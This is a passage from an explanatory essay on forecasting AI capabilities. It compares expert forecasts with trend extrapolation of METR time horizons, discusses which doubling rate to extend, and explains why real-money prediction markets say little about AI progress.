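The people and the trend line made nearly the same forecasts and the same mistakes. The trend line was slightly closer on both benchmarks, but two are too few to show that it is the better method. Its forecasts here are for models with the best available supporting software, and for models with a simple set-up it predicted only 54% and 55%.

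Forecasters who extrapolate must also choose which trend to extend, and for METR's horizons this choice matters most. The 50% horizon doubled roughly every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but Redwood Research puts the doubling time within 2025 at about three and a half months. Claude Opus 4.5 had a five-hour horizon at the end of 2025. A year of growth from there would give about 16 hours at the slower rate and about 54 at the faster one.

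*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast Cotra made in January 2026. She calculated that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and raised her median to 24 hours in case progress had sped up. By early March she thought 24 hours was clearly too low.

The institute's panel also seems to have followed the slower trend, perhaps without calculating it. Doubling every seven months from 1.5 hours on 20 April gives a horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of December, equal to the experts' median. At the faster rate, the horizon would be almost 8 hours. The experts did not expect an 80% horizon of 8 hours until 2030, but even the slower trend would reach that by early 2027 if it started from METR's May figure.

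### How little of this is real money

None of these scored records comes from a real-money exchange. Hypermind and the Metaculus tournament paid for accuracy, but participants didn't risk their own money. Manifold's traders bet play money, and the other forecasters answered questionnaires or competed for reputation.

Kalshi and Polymarket have settled contracts on AI, but few of them concern capability, and those few are hard to use. The contracts on the 2025 Olympiad were about a prize for public models, and those on Arena scores attracted so little trading that their prices contradicted each other. The large studies of the exchanges don't isolate AI. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* puts technology launches under "Other", along with celebrity events and meme markets. That category holds 42.5% of Polymarket's markets, so traders could be badly wrong about AI without visibly affecting the results.

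A researcher could score the AI contracts in Polymarket's public records, but there are probably too few independent questions to detect a bias unless it is large.
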